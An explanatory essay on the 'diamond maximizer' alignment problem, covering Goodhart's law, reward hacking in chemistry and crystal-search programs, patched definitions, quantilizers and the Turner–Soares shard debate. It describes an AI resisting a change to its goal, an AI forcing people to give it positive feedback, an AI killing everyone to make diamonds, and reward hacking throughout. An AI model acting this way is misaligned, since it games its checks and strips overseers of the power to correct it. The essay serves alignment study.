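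El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on the gap between the proxy and the true goal, particularly on how common very large gaps are. If large gaps are rare enough, optimizing the proxy still helps. If they are more common, further optimization becomes useless (weak Goodhart) or harmful (strong Goodhart). In the worst case, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the expected value of the true goal falls without limit.

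Earlier proofs assumed that the gap was statistically independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that dependence between the goal and the gap doesn't change the kind of effect when extreme values of both are rare. They also give an example in which only the gap has frequent extreme values and optimizing too far does harm.

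These results concern options drawn from a probability distribution, and nobody has one for carbon structures. A useful parallel is that a structure wrongly counted as diamond does much more harm if it can outscore diamond than if it can only tie. Both counting rules allow such structures. Under the published definition, the ductile metal K6-carbon scores almost exactly the same as diamond, whereas if the agent counts separate diamonds, neopentane outscores gemstones by a factor of 2 × 10²¹.

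A proxy can also fail by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay at an intermediate step or move on to its real goal. Reaching the real goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can get more. If the proxy gives even M/20 for each moment at the intermediate step, staying there yields a higher average reward. Similarly, a goal that gave a small reward for collected carbon as well as for finished diamond could leave an agent collecting carbon.

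Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, set out conditions under which a very capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will produce a catastrophe. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The first is the best result available from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of what people want, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is the result when a capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to human preferences.

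Under these conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competence in pursuing the goal. Specifying a safe goal would take an impractical amount of information, because the specification must contain at least as many bits as the goal has to convey about the designer's preferences. This fits Yudkowsky's reason for choosing diamond as a simple substitute for human values.

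Marklund and colleagues also point out that most documented cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without achieving what its designers intended, are harmless and that designers can usually fix them by changing the goal. In their model, limiting the agent's capabilities also helps. The programs that chemists and physicists use to search for molecules and crystals provide several such cases of reward hacking.

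### Searches that exploit a faulty energy model

Many of these programs look for the structure with the lowest energy. Exact energies are slow to calculate, so they often use an approximation, and a thorough search tends to find structures for which the approximation is wrong.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes an early case in which William Punch worked with physicists who wanted a new low-energy structure similar to a buckyball. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an evolutionary program searched for arrangements with low energy. It found some with very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point.

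The physicists asked Punch's team why its genetic algorithm had violated the laws of physics. The team replied that the physics model should have caught the problem. The physicists changed the model to prevent atoms from overlapping, but the next search violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Zhu's team had guarded against a similar collapse in the density search described earlier.

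The same collection includes an optical system in which one lens was more than 20 metres thick. It met the formal specification, which set no limit on thickness, and performed twice as well as earlier designs. It fits Russell's observation better than Punch's overlapping atoms do, because a thick lens is physically possible.

Newer searches often use a learned interatomic potential, a program trained on quantum calculations to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) explains that these can contain false minima, where an incorrect structure appears to have low energy. A simulation easily enters a false minimum and then has difficulty leaving, even if the potential is accurate everywhere else.

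*Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization* (Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of these potentials in evolutionary searches for the crystal structures of twelve compounds. Each search made about 10,000 local improvements to candidate structures. For silver perchlorate, all twelve potentials gave false structures containing oxygen molecules a lower energy than the accepted crystal. The difference was 0.16 to 0.22 eV per atom for eleven of the potentials and about 10 eV per atom for the twelfth, which is more than the energy needed to separate diamond into single atoms.

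The mistake was easy to spot because chemists already know the structure of silver perchlorate. Marcial and colleagues suggest that the potentials' training data contained too little molecular oxygen, and that more examples should fix the problem. But more data can also make things worse. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025) found false minima for molecules in every learned potential it tested, and more of them in specialized models trained on extra data from the same kind of search.

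Marcial's team also found an error in the quantum calculations used as the standard. For the compound Na₂CN₂, the search produced an unusually open crystal. The standard method ranked it slightly above the known crystal, but every other quantum method they tried ranked it well below.

With nearly all the potentials, however, the searches found the correct structure for most of the compounds. For MgB₃C₃, the search found a crystal that was more stable than those previously proposed, according to every quantum method. These results are better evidence of how often such searches fail than Lehman's collection, whose editors chose its 32 anecdotes because they were surprising.

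False minima also affect some methods more than others. *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026) found false minima in which a few lead atoms were only 0.13 to 0.17 nanometres apart, less than half the normal distance. Simulations that sampled structures according to their probability never reached them, because they occupy a tiny part of the range of possible structures. These minima were also shallow, but a search for the lowest possible energy would favour a deeper one, however rare it was.

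The analogy with the diamond maximizer is weak here, because the published definition scores real carbon. An agent might waste time planning to put all its atoms at one point, but the plan would fail when tried and gain the agent nothing. Overstretched diamond is a similar case, but neopentane and T-carbon are not.

### Molecules that satisfy the benchmark

The closest parallels to neopentane are structures that actually meet a written rule. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) looked for weaknesses in the tests chemists use for programs that propose new molecules. These tests reward a program for producing valid, varied and new molecules that resemble a training set.

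Renz's team built a deliberately trivial program, AddCarbon, which inserts one carbon atom into a molecule from the training set. The summary *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* reports that it achieved almost perfect scores. Renz and colleagues report that it beat every standard model except one neural network on GuacaMol, a widely used set of tests. A molecule only had to be absent from the training set to count as novel, so adding one atom was enough. Because the team designed this exploit, it shows that the tests had a gap, but not that an ordinary search would have found it.

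In their second experiment, Renz and colleagues trained several programs to predict whether a molecule would act on a particular protein. They used one program's predictions as the score for three search methods and kept the other programs as controls. As the searches continued, the score rose, but the control predictions lagged far behind and sometimes fell. They concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of the scoring program, and suggested stopping a search when the control predictions stop improving.

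Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, disputed this conclusion. They set aside some of the original molecules and found that the predictors already disagreed about them. For one protein, the molecules that the main predictor rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 with a control predictor. The datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules each, with as few as 40 active. On new tasks where the predictors initially agreed, the searches did not show the same failure.

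Langevin and colleagues accept that searches might still exploit such quirks, and that the molecules the searches produce are often unstable or impossible to make. The review *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar warning about newer systems based on language models and adds toxicity to these problems. Chemists care about stability, toxicity and ease of manufacture, but a simple activity score leaves them out.

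*PairIT* (2026) reports a clearer case. Its program learns to modify a starting molecule so that a predictor rates it higher. Without a penalty for straying from the starting molecule, the program settled on molecules that the predictor overrated and that had almost nothing in common with the original. The share of results that were valid, new and improved fell to zero on a task about crossing the blood-brain barrier and to 22% on one about HIV. Adding a penalty for low similarity restored the resemblance while keeping predicted activity high.

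### Three exploits in one crystal generator

Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, give the most detailed account of a search for crystals going wrong. They used rewards to train a program to generate more crystals that were new, distinct from one another and fairly stable. The stability score compared each crystal's energy with that of the most stable known material or mixture of materials with the same composition.

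At first the reward had no upper limit. The program moved towards a narrow group of lithium–oxygen compounds that the learned potential wrongly predicted to be far more stable than any known material. The researchers then capped the reward, so that a crystal got no extra reward for scoring better than known materials.

The program next drifted towards compositions with few known materials, where a crystal can easily match those it is compared with. The researchers therefore gave neither reward nor penalty when there were fewer than 12 materials for comparison.

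This created an area in which the program was never penalized. The share of its crystals in that area rose from 19% to 58% during training, and almost all of the growth came from crystals of a single element in a new arrangement, such as magnesium with its atoms packed in a different pattern. On the field's standard benchmark, the program's success rate rose from 13.4% before training to 37.6% after it. The problem was that 53.5% of these successes contained only one element.

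The researchers then gave every single-element crystal the lowest reward. The final program reached a success rate of 45.5%, and only 4 of its 1,138 successes were single elements. Separate quantum calculations confirmed 63 of the 67 stability claims that had enough known materials for comparison. They could not settle the stability of 21 other crystals because the quantum reference data also lacked the competing materials.

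The lithium–oxygen compounds depended on a wrong energy, as Punch's overlapping atoms did. The repacked metals are much more like the diamond cases. Their energies were roughly right, and they met the benchmark's written conditions for a new material. The hundreds of four-connected carbon networks are also repackings of one element, and they satisfy the four-neighbour rule just as legitimately.

A comparison in the same paper gave a result similar to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem predicts. Instead of training the program, the researchers generated 47,795 crystals and kept the 2,500 that scored best for stability. The share of stable crystals rose, but the share of new ones fell from 82.1% to 11.5%, because the most stable crystals were mostly already known. The selection score left out novelty, which the theorem predicts would fall to zero in an unlimited search.

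A program like this explores only part of the possible range, and what it finds depends on where it starts. An ideal maximizer would find the highest score wherever it was, so its results should be more extreme. Its designers might also have fewer chances to correct it. Prakash and colleagues could inspect each version's output and change the reward before training another, and a failed version wasted only computing time. A diamond maximizer that already controlled large amounts of carbon would have reason to resist such a change, since with a new goal it would probably make less of whatever the old one rewarded.

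## Attempts to repair the definition

Prakash and colleagues changed their crystal generator's reward three times, and the last version mostly did what they wanted. Someone writing a definition of diamond could similarly add a clause to exclude each unwanted optimum, such as neopentane or T-carbon.

Yudkowsky expects such bans to fail for most goals, because the best remaining option is likely to be another extreme. In one example, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. Its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds helpers that cause the flood. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a longer sequence, in which an AI meant to make people happy keeps finding the option closest to the forbidden one that the ban doesn't cover. Its programmers penalize it for giving people heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize all known drugs,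 and it plans to invent a new one. Once they have covered every drug, it considers paying humans to hand out heroin.

Diamond is a good test of this claim because the next-best structure after each ban follows from chemistry. As before, figures without a named source are new calculations from standard constants and earlier results.

### Symmetry, angles and lengths

The volume score favored structures far from diamond, so it needs the most repair. IUPAC requires a cubic crystal, and a stricter definition might also require diamond's space group, the full set of symmetries of its repeating pattern. These requirements exclude hexagonal diamond, whose inclusion few people would have minded, but they still admit T-carbon, the main problem, because it has the same space group as diamond.

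The author might next require bond angles of 109.5° and bond lengths of 0.1545 nanometres. This would exclude T-carbon, which has 60° angles. But the clause needs some tolerance because atoms always vibrate. If a bond behaves like a spring vibrating at diamond's main frequency, its length typically differs from the average by 0.0046 nanometres, or 3%, even at absolute zero. A rule that required every bond to be within 1% of the specified length at every instant would reject real diamond nearly all the time. Applying the tolerance to the atoms' average positions avoids this problem.

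With a 1% tolerance on average bond length, the best lattice is diamond with every bond 1% too long, which fills 3.0% more space. An agent scored on density would instead make every bond 1% too short, by holding its diamond at a pressure of about 14 gigapascals, and gain 3.1%. The optimum has moved to the edge of the tolerance, as Yudkowsky's claim predicts, though few owners would notice that their diamond was 1% too wide. A 5% tolerance would allow gains of about 16%, so the size of the gain depends on the tolerance the definition's author chooses.

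### A minimum size

An agent that maximizes the number of separate diamonds can satisfy all of these clauses by making neopentane. A space group describes an infinite crystal, so to cover small pieces, the space-group clause has to accept fragments of that crystal, including neopentane's five carbons. The angles between their bonds match diamond's, and the bonds are 0.1537 nanometres long, 0.5% shorter than diamond's.

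The obvious remedy is a minimum size, but the result depends on how the author measures size.

| Minimum size | What the agent could make | Diamonds per gram of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 millimetres long | Needles 1 nanometre wide | 5.7 × 10¹³ |
| 5 millimetres across in every direction | Hollow balls with walls 10 nanometres thick | 3.6 × 10⁵ |
| 10²² counted atoms | Solid stones of one carat | 5 |

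The needles and hollow balls are much like the new drugs in Arbital's story. Both structures satisfy the wording with as little diamond as possible.

Measuring size in counted atoms removes the agent's reason to make stones thin or hollow. Those shapes have more surface, and surface atoms don't count, so each stone would need more carbon to reach the minimum. The agent still makes every stone exactly the minimum size, but someone who asked for as many diamonds as possible, each at least one carat, would probably be pleased with the result.

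### Purity

The published definition adds up atoms and already favours large diamonds, so it doesn't need a minimum size. A ban on impurities might be useful, to stop the agent from building colour centres and boron wiring into its diamonds.

Suppose that a single foreign atom disqualifies the whole diamond, and that the agent's best crystals contain one foreign atom per trillion. A diamond of k atoms then fails with a probability of about k/10¹², as long as that number is small. Smaller diamonds are safer, but they lose a larger fraction of their atoms at the surface, about 2.8/k^(1/3). The total loss is:

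loss(k) = 2.8/k^(1/3) + k/10¹²

It is smallest when k is about 9.5 × 10⁸, which gives a sphere 0.2 micrometres across, so the clause leads the agent to make dust instead of asteroids. Purer crystals increase the best size only slowly, because the best radius grows with the fourth root of the purity. For even a one-millimetre diamond to be the best size, the agent would have to limit impurities to one foreign atom in every nine kilograms.

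The four-neighbour rule already handled impurities more sensibly, because each foreign atom removed only five atoms from the count.

Neither rule prevents the agent from storing data in isotopes, since carbon-13 is still carbon. If the definition required pure carbon-12, the agent could move its data to the surface, where hydrogen usually takes the place of a missing carbon neighbour. Ordinary hydrogen could stand for 0 and deuterium, its heavier isotope, for 1. At 18 sites per square nanometre, a body with the ideal radius of 22.7 kilometres could store about 10²⁹ bits, which is still an enormous amount, though far less than the isotopes inside could hold.

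### Where the patching stops

Each clause that worked capped the reward for a given amount of carbon close to the reward for real diamond. With the 1% tolerance, no lattice can fill much more than 1.03 times the volume of diamond. With the minimum of 10²² counted atoms, a gram of carbon can't make more than five diamonds. Banning T-carbon by name would only have made another hollow network the optimum.

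The published definition already has such a ceiling. A large piece of ordinary diamond in empty space comes within about one part in 10¹¹ of the highest possible score, so no other network can beat it by more than that. A new clause can remove some of the ties without creating a new winner, as long as it tests atoms by their immediate surroundings. The purity clause went wrong because it tested whole pieces.

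Most people would probably be satisfied with a single clause that counts an atom only if its four neighbours and their twelve other neighbours are bonded in the pattern of cubic diamond, with average bond lengths and angles within 1% of diamond's. This excludes K6-carbon, T-carbon, BC8 and hexagonal diamond. Two layers of atoms at a (111) surface would then fail instead of one, so the best radius would grow from 22.7 to about 28.6 kilometres. The agent could still stretch its diamond to the edge of the tolerance to slow the atoms' vibrations, but the gain would be too small to justify the frame.

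Patching therefore seems to work for this goal, and Arbital's conditions for when it fails explain why. The problem keeps returning when the options are too varied for anyone to describe all the near neighbours of a forbidden one, and when the designer can't state exactly what is valuable. Neither condition holds in tic-tac-toe, where a rule against playing in the centre leaves no square that is almost the centre. The possible surroundings of one carbon atom are more varied than a tic-tac-toe board, but far less varied than the ways of making people happy.

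A clause excluding minds inside the crystal would be harder to write, because checking an atom's neighbours can't show whether the whole crystal is computing, let alone whether it can suffer. The patched definition also doesn't stop a maximizer from taking the carbon in people's bodies. Closing either gap would mean specifying the complicated values that the diamond problem was meant to avoid.

In a comment under the Arbital article, Paul Christiano agreed that a goal with ad hoc penalties attached looks hopeless. He took this as a reason not to build AI systems that maximize an explicitly written goal, and doubted that reasonable researchers would try. The reply was that the alternatives might also search for a maximum at some stage.

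### Settling for enough

The simplest change to the agent is to make it satisfice, or stop at a result that is good enough. It could aim for a million diamonds instead of as many as possible.

Limiting the goal to a million diamonds does not fix a faulty definition. If any molecule with a counted atom is a diamond, then 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ grams of neopentane contains a million diamonds. An agent looking for the acceptable plan that takes the least effort would make that much gas and stop. This is much safer than turning a planet into gas, but the client would still have no diamonds.

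A fixed target can also reward extreme precautions, as it did for the agent told to keep exactly fifteen diamonds. The agent could instead accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. But Yudkowsky points out that flooding the room would pass that test for the cauldron-filling machine, and that some other part of its search might select the flood, for instance because that plan takes up less disk space. Building a second agent that maximizes the score could also pass the test.

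Limiting the total reward doesn't reliably stop a learning system from exploiting its reward either. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested rewards modelled on hunger, in which an agent earns reward by reducing a need. The rewards over an episode add up to the need at the start minus the need at the end, so the total can never exceed the starting need. In more than one task, a standard learning method still found ways to get the satisfaction signal without doing the task. The limit reduces what the agent can gain from extreme behaviour, but doesn't reduce its incentive to take shortcuts.

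### Sampling from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact way to keep an agent from trying too hard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent called a quantilizer, which starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1, the agent imitates people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that people might take.

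Suppose a client wants as many diamonds as possible, and ordinary diamond makers' plans are equally likely to yield any number of stones from 0 to 1,000. One plan in a million instead fills a tank with neopentane and counts each molecule as a diamond.

| Fraction q | Average stones if the plan is ordinary | Chance of neopentane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 950 | 1 in 100,000 |
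| 0.01 | 995 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 999.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | none | certain |

A maximizer would choose the gas every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 nearly doubles the average number of stones while keeping the gas very unlikely. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 adds fewer than five stones and makes the gas ten times as likely.

A quantilizer never chooses an action more than 1/q times as often as the original distribution does. Taylor showed that its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of choosing at random from that distribution, whatever form the harm takes. Unlike a patch, this bound doesn't require anyone to list the bad plans in advance.

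The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many choices in a row. Suppose the gas plan takes six steps, each of which ranks in the top tenth of options and would be taken by one diamond maker in ten. People would complete all six steps one time in a million, but an agent that quantilized each step separately with q = 0.1 would complete them every time. MIRI also warned that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected scores.

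*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the written score may overrate an action by any amount but can underrate it by only a limited amount. Neopentane fits this case because its score is far too high. If the score can also underrate an action by any amount, the guarantee disappears and plain imitation is safer.

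Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. A hopping robot, for example, earned points for leaning forward, when the real aim was to stay up and travel far. Agents trained to maximize the flawed scores did poorly at the real aims in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, when it used the top 1% of the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, a pinball game and a car between two hills, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

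The original distribution is a serious obstacle for a diamond maximizer because no human plan has ever produced an asteroid of diamond. A quantilizer based on human plans would run a good diamond factory instead. *Embedded Agency* also raises the questions of where a trustworthy distribution comes from and how anyone would choose an acceptable risk. It points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. In response to a similar worry, MIRI said that a quantilizer may avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under its distribution. This helps only if the distribution covers the ways of building new agents.

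### Staying close to known diamonds

Current AI training often uses a softer form of the same idea. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes limits on how far a system may drift from a trusted pattern of behaviour. *PairIT*'s penalty for straying from the starting molecule was one example.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives how strong such a penalty should be when the written score and the true goal have a correlation of r. The weight is √(1 − r²)/r, which is 0.48 for r = 0.9, 1.7 for r = 0.5 and 9.9 for r = 0.1. The weaker the correlation, the closer the agent should stay to trusted behaviour. The resulting objective is a pessimistic estimate of the agent's true improvement over that behaviour.

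*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty of this kind keeps the system close to the example behaviour even when the example is poor, while a weak one lets the system exploit mistakes in the score.

The article *conservative concept* applies similar caution to the meaning of a word. Suppose that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of an unknown category. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits them, but it also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is almost as simple and much narrower. A conservative agent looks for a simple rule that covers the known examples and as little else as possible.

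Like the rule "all odd numbers", the four-neighbour rule specifies one property that all diamonds share and leaves the rest open. A conservative rule learned from gemstones might require clear cubic crystals of nearly pure carbon, weighing between a hundredth of a carat and a few thousand carats. It would exclude neopentane, T-carbon and 23-kilometre asteroids even if nobody had thought of them. It would also exclude some things people might want, such as a diamond larger than any yet found.

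An agent that counted diamonds under this rule would make each one a hundredth of a carat. The article warns more generally that a strong enough search may find a dangerous case even inside a narrow category. It also suggests applying the same caution to plans, so that an agent would make diamonds by familiar methods and ask its users to check a step such as taking apart a star.

The agent could also ask people about doubtful cases. A programmer could quickly settle whether hexagonal diamond counts, for example. This only works if the agent recognises that a case is doubtful. An agent that follows the published definition would not ask about K6-carbon, because it passes the four-neighbour rule. An agent whose score depended on the answers would also have a reason to influence them. Steven Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) gives the example of an AI that forces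 people to give it positive feedback because that feedback is part of its reward.

### Turner's alternative to a definition

All of these remedies start from a written score or a rule for what counts as diamond. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that an AI could come to want diamonds without either. The plan begins with a model that has already learned, from large amounts of data about the world, a concept of diamond much like a person's. Its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds, then swap in sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects and penalize it for approaching those. Turner expects the easiest change for training to make is to connect the existing diamond concept to the model's decisions.

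The tasks then become harder, from walking across a room to winning chess games and solving mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. Turner calls a learned influence on decisions a shard, and expects the diamond shard to grow strongest because diamonds are present whenever the AI is rewarded. Once the AI understands its own training, it should protect this shard, since an AI that stopped caring about diamonds would make fewer of them. The story ends with the AI killing everyone and making many diamonds. Turner accepts this because the exercise tests only whether people could give an AI a goal of their choosing.

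Such an AI would steer towards typical diamonds, and nobody would have to decide which molecular arrangements count as diamond. Neopentane is a gas and would hardly resemble the diamonds the AI had learned from, so the AI should have little reason to make it.

Turner also argued that the AI would not look for things that its own concept of diamond would wrongly include. People who value time with friends don't seek an experience that would merely convince them they were with friends, because they can see that it would involve no friends. Similarly, an AI that wants diamonds and can predict the results of its plans would reject a plan to trick itself. Turner contrasted this with an AI that wants a high rating from an evaluator, which would have an incentive to look for the evaluator's mistakes.

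One objection is that an AI could make the wrong thing without fooling itself. If training leaves it wanting both diamonds and some easier-to-make material that also fits its concept of diamond, it will make that material without seeing this as a mistake. By Turner's argument, the AI will protect whatever it has come to want, so a great deal depends on the early training.

The plan also has a counting rule, though its author doesn't discuss it as one. To make the AI care about quantity, the trainers offer it gambles, such as two diamonds for certain or an even chance of five, and reward it for taking the better bet. This teaches it to count separate diamonds, the same rule that led to neopentane. Here the AI's learned concept of diamond would set a minimum size, so the likely result is a vast number of very small stones that still look like diamonds, which few people would object to.

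### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who works with Yudkowsky, doubted that the training would lead to this AI. Training only about diamonds produces a simple robot that walks towards them. Training that requires real thought also rewards other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently, and these can become goals in themselves. The diamond goal might also split into separate desires for glitter, for stones cut in a certain style or for being near diamonds.

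Soares expected the trouble to become serious when the AI began examining its own goals and settling conflicts between them. The strongest impulse doesn't always prevail in such conflicts. For example, people who enjoy mocking their opponents but feel slightly uneasy about it may eventually act on the unease. Soares thought the best outcome by the AI's final standards would probably be a universe full of something other than diamond.

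Turner agreed that other goals would form alongside the diamond shard, and that forming the shard properly was one of the steps most likely to fail. But a strong diamond shard should resist any settlement that led to no diamonds, just as it would resist any other plan that did. Turner expected the goals to divide resources, perhaps with some comets going to diamonds and others to something else.

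The two also disagreed about what problem they were solving. Soares pointed out that the original challenge was to aim an AI at one simple target exactly, because that would teach researchers to aim an AI at anything. An AI that makes some diamonds among other things doesn't meet that challenge. Turner replied that the plan was never meant to produce a maximizer, and that pure maximizers were the wrong problem to choose. He argued that real minds care about several things, and that a search through every possible plan is almost certain to find the ones that exploit mistakes in the score.

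If Soares is right about the problem, someone still has to define diamond exactly, and the patched definition is a reasonable answer. It would be only part of a solution, since nobody knows how to make an AI pursue it. If Turner is right, the exact wording matters much less than what the AI learns early on.

A commenter under Turner's post questioned whether the effects of early training would last. The plan depends on the first successful shard shaping everything that follows, but larger neural networks change less with each update, so the order of training may matter less in them. The same commenter noted that larger networks usually get more data, which might make the order matter again.

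### Learned concepts under pressure

Byrnes gives a reason to expect further training to do harm. In a possible future AI that learns roughly as a brain does, motivations would become better and better predictions of reward. Byrnes argues that they tend to end up fitting the reward too well, including its errors and edge cases. Under Turner's plan, an AI rewarded for being near diamonds might eventually want whatever triggers the reward, whether or not a diamond is present.

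*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives some experimental evidence of what happens when a search optimizes hard against a learned judgement. It studied systems that control robots from camera images and written instructions. A system proposes N actions, and learned verifiers score them for safety and progress on the task. As N grows, the top-scoring action is increasingly likely to be one the verifiers have overrated.

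Choosing at random among the high-scoring actions, with better-scoring actions more likely to be chosen, helped a little. The robot safely completed 43.8% of tasks unaided, and good settings with 75 candidates raised that by about 8 or 9 percentage points. Making the choice depend only weakly on the scores lost most of that gain, because it ignored useful information in them. No single setting was best for every kind of error.

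These results support Soares's worry that a learned stand-in for a goal can fail when it is optimized hard. They also fit Turner's warning against designs that maximize verifiers' scores, which is what the search does. To distinguish between the two views, an experiment would have to train an AI to have a goal of its own, make it much more capable, and then see what it chose to build.
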